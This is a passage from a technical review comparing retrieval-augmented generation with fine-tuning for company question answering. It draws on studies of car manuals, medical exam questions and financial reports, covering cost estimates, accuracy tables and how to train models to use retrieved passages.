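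The experts rated both systems on some of the same yes-or-no questions. They found 91.3% of the retrieval system's answers understandable and 74.0% suitable for real use, both far higher than for the fine-tuned model. However, 27.6% of the retrieval system's answers contained some inconsistency. Sagor and colleagues note that retrieval depends heavily on how well the documents cover the subject.

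### Car manuals and the cost of a wrong answer

*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on company documents. The team, from BMW and two Munich universities, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models on car manuals. They also tested the GPT models on internal reports of vehicle faults. They fine-tuned the models on more than 10,000 generated question-answer pairs from each collection, which should work better than raw text, but retrieval still gave more accurate answers throughout.

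The results may make retrieval look better than it is, because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single manual section or fault report, and a search could return that same text. GPT-4o also graded the answers.

Sturm and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of getting a correct answer:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{G+V+H(1-R)(1-S)}{1-R(1-S)}$$

G is the cost of running the model once, V is the cost of checking its answer, and H is the cost of finding the answer by hand. S is the share of answers that are correct, and R is the chance that a user tries again after a wrong one. V is set at $0.10 and H at $1.

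If users never retry, the cost is G + V + H(1 − S), so each percentage point of accuracy saves one cent. Adding ten manual sections to a GPT-4o prompt costs about 0.3 cents at the study's prices, so retrieval pays for itself if it raises accuracy by a third of a percentage point. On the fault reports, an unadapted model was wrong so often that its expected cost was $1.43, more than doing the work by hand.

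### Retrieval compared with rewritten text

Training on rewritten text comes much closer to matching retrieval than training on raw text does. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the EntiGraph documents, Llama 3 8B scored 56.2% after training on rewritten text, 60.4% with retrieval instead, and 62.6% with both.

Han, Kim and colleagues then found a training method that slightly outperformed retrieval. Half of their training text was generated questions, with answers that included a short explanation. The other half was documents written with Active Reading, each focused on one of those questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on the EntiGraph documents, medical records and financial reports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

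| Documents | Model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and books | Llama | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Articles and books | Qwen | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical records | Llama | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medical records | Qwen | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial reports | Llama | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial reports | Qwen | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training alone beat retrieval alone in five of the six tests, but some of these leads could be due to chance. The financial test had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The evidence for combining the two is stronger, because the combination beat retrieval alone in all six tests, by an average of 5.9 points.

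Han, Kim and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval on the articles and books, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 142 times as many rewritten tokens as original ones, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as many. At the first ratio, the company with 5 million tokens of manuals would need 710 million rewritten tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model.

They estimate that the computation for 700 million tokens, including the rewriting, would take 18.5 hours on one H100 processor, but this assumes peak speed and no overhead. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured, one pass through that text would take about 32 hours on eight H100s, not counting the rewriting. The team would also have to train again when the manuals change. The study mixed in general text to limit forgetting, but did not examine in depth how much the models forgot.

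### Putting whole documents in the prompt

A model that accepts long prompts may not need to retrieve chunks. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which giving the model the full text was generally more accurate than retrieval but cost much more.

*LongR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to find and use evidence in long prompts. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, the model beat both simple retrieval and a system that could search repeatedly. Retrieval can fail when a chunk closely matches a question but lacks the context needed to answer it. However, some of the simple retrieval systems used models with their extended reasoning switched off, so retrieval alone doesn't explain the difference.

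Sending all 5 million tokens of manuals each time would cost about $14 per question at the GPT-4o price in the BMW study, even if the prompt could hold them. Sending one manual of 10,000 tokens would cost less than 3 cents. A sensible compromise is to search for the right manual and supply all of it, which also keeps the torque value next to the pump's name.

### When the search returns the wrong passage

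Retrieving a poor passage can be worse than retrieving nothing. Shin and Kim's models scored 0.231 with no text and 0.100 with the wrong corpus. The most dangerous passage for a pump question may come from the manual for a similar pump, because it looks relevant and gives a plausible torque value.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that passages retrieved for factual questions were often on the right topic but did not consistently contain the name or date needed.

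*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found no significant benefit from retrieval in two 4-billion-parameter models. On 1,273 medical exam questions, the general model Gemma 3 scored 46.4% without retrieval and 47.3% with it. MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine, scored 53.3% without retrieval and 51.4% with it.

Retrieval changed many more individual answers than these small differences suggest. It corrected 124 of MedGemma's wrong answers but made 148 correct ones wrong. The passages explained answers from a different exam, so many may not have helped. The questions also depend more on reasoning than on looking up a fact, and a small model may have trouble using three extra passages. The result is a good reason to test retrieval before relying on it, but it is little evidence about questions whose answers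 are in the documents.

A model can also overlook the right passage when the prompt contains others. In *T-RAG*, Fatehkia, Lucas and Chawla (2024) put the relevant text in the middle of the prompt, between unrelated chunks. Llama-2 7B answered 26 of 39 questions correctly with two unrelated chunks, but only 13 with ten. Newer models probably handle this better, but adding more chunks to make up for a weak search can still make answers worse.

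When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, a team can check whether the right page was in the prompt. If it wasn't, the search needs work; otherwise, the model failed to use the page, and better search won't help. In the EntiGraph experiment, the prompt included at least one chunk from the right article for 99.6% of questions, yet accuracy was only 60.4%. GPT-4 reached 86.1% when given the whole article.

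### Reasons to train anyway

Some questions draw on too many documents for a search to collect. A user might ask which design changes have reduced seal failures across 500 manuals, and a search that returns eight chunks can't cover that. *CRMA* (2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on three collections of notes and found that fine-tuning won 83.3% of comparisons on questions that required inference, while retrieval was better for looking things up.

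Adding information to the prompt can also help with such questions, without training the model. Fatehkia and colleagues worked with an organisation that needed lists of its departments, so they stored its structure as a tree and added the relevant branches to the prompt. This raised the number of correct answers to complex questions from 10 to 15 out of 22.

Specialised vocabulary can also make a search fail, for example when technicians use a nickname that no manual contains. Adding a list of nicknames to the search is an easier first step than fine-tuning. Jargon alone is a weak reason to fine-tune. GPT-4o classed 16% of the words in BMW's fault reports as unusual, compared with 1% in the car manuals, and retrieval still beat fine-tuning on both.

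Training is cheaper per question only at high volumes. At the prices Sturm and colleagues used, hosting a fine-tuned GPT-4o cost $1.70 an hour, while retrieval added about a third of a cent to each question about the car manuals, including the cost of its longer answers. The fine-tuned model would be cheaper to run above about 500 questions an hour, not counting the cost of its extra mistakes.

Offline use is rarely a good reason to fine-tune, because retrieval can run offline too. If the company splits its 5 million tokens into 10,000 chunks and stores 1,024 numbers for each, the text and vectors take up about 60 megabytes, far less than even a compressed 8-billion-parameter model. Training makes more sense if the device is too slow to process the longer prompts that retrieval creates.

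A required style or format is a better reason to fine-tune. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fine-tuning for this and retrieval for knowledge that changes often. However, *CRMA* found that with small models, retrieval imitated the style of the notes better than fine-tuning did. A few examples in the prompt may therefore be enough, and they are quicker to test than fine-tuning.

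### Training a model to use retrieved passages

Training a model on raw text and then adding retrieval doesn't always combine the benefits of both. In the study by Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral scored 87.5% with retrieval alone, but 81.0% with retrieval after training on raw text. The training had apparently made the model worse at using the retrieved passages.

Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?* when they fine-tuned two models on 200 to 1,000 question-answer pairs and used them in a retrieval system. The original models nearly always did better. In the worst case, Llama 2's accuracy rating fell from 4.38 to 3.14 out of 5 and its completeness rating from 4.55 to 2.35. The larger fall in completeness could mean that the model had learned to give short answers. A Mistral model graded the answers, and the researchers tried few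 training settings.

Other combinations of fine-tuning and retrieval have done better. Han, Kim and colleagues improved on retrieval in all six tests after training on varied rewritten text. In the BMW study, fine-tuning made no detectable difference to retrieval with Llama 3.3 70B on the manuals or with GPT-4o on the fault reports. Fatehkia and colleagues report 27 correct answers out of 37 with a fine-tuned model and retrieval, against 21 for retrieval alone and 20 for fine-tuning alone. But their combined system also searched generated question-answer pairs and the department tree, so the gain may not come from fine-tuning.

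A more direct approach is to put retrieved passages in the training examples. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes instruction tuning as a way to fit a model to retrieval and gives InstructRetro as an example. For the pump company, a training prompt could contain the torque question, the right P-40 page and a page about a similar pump, with "85 N·m" as the response. In other examples, the right page would be missing and the response would be that the supplied pages don't give the torque. This trains the model to choose between passages and to report when the answer is absent. The torque values stay in the documents, where the company can correct them.
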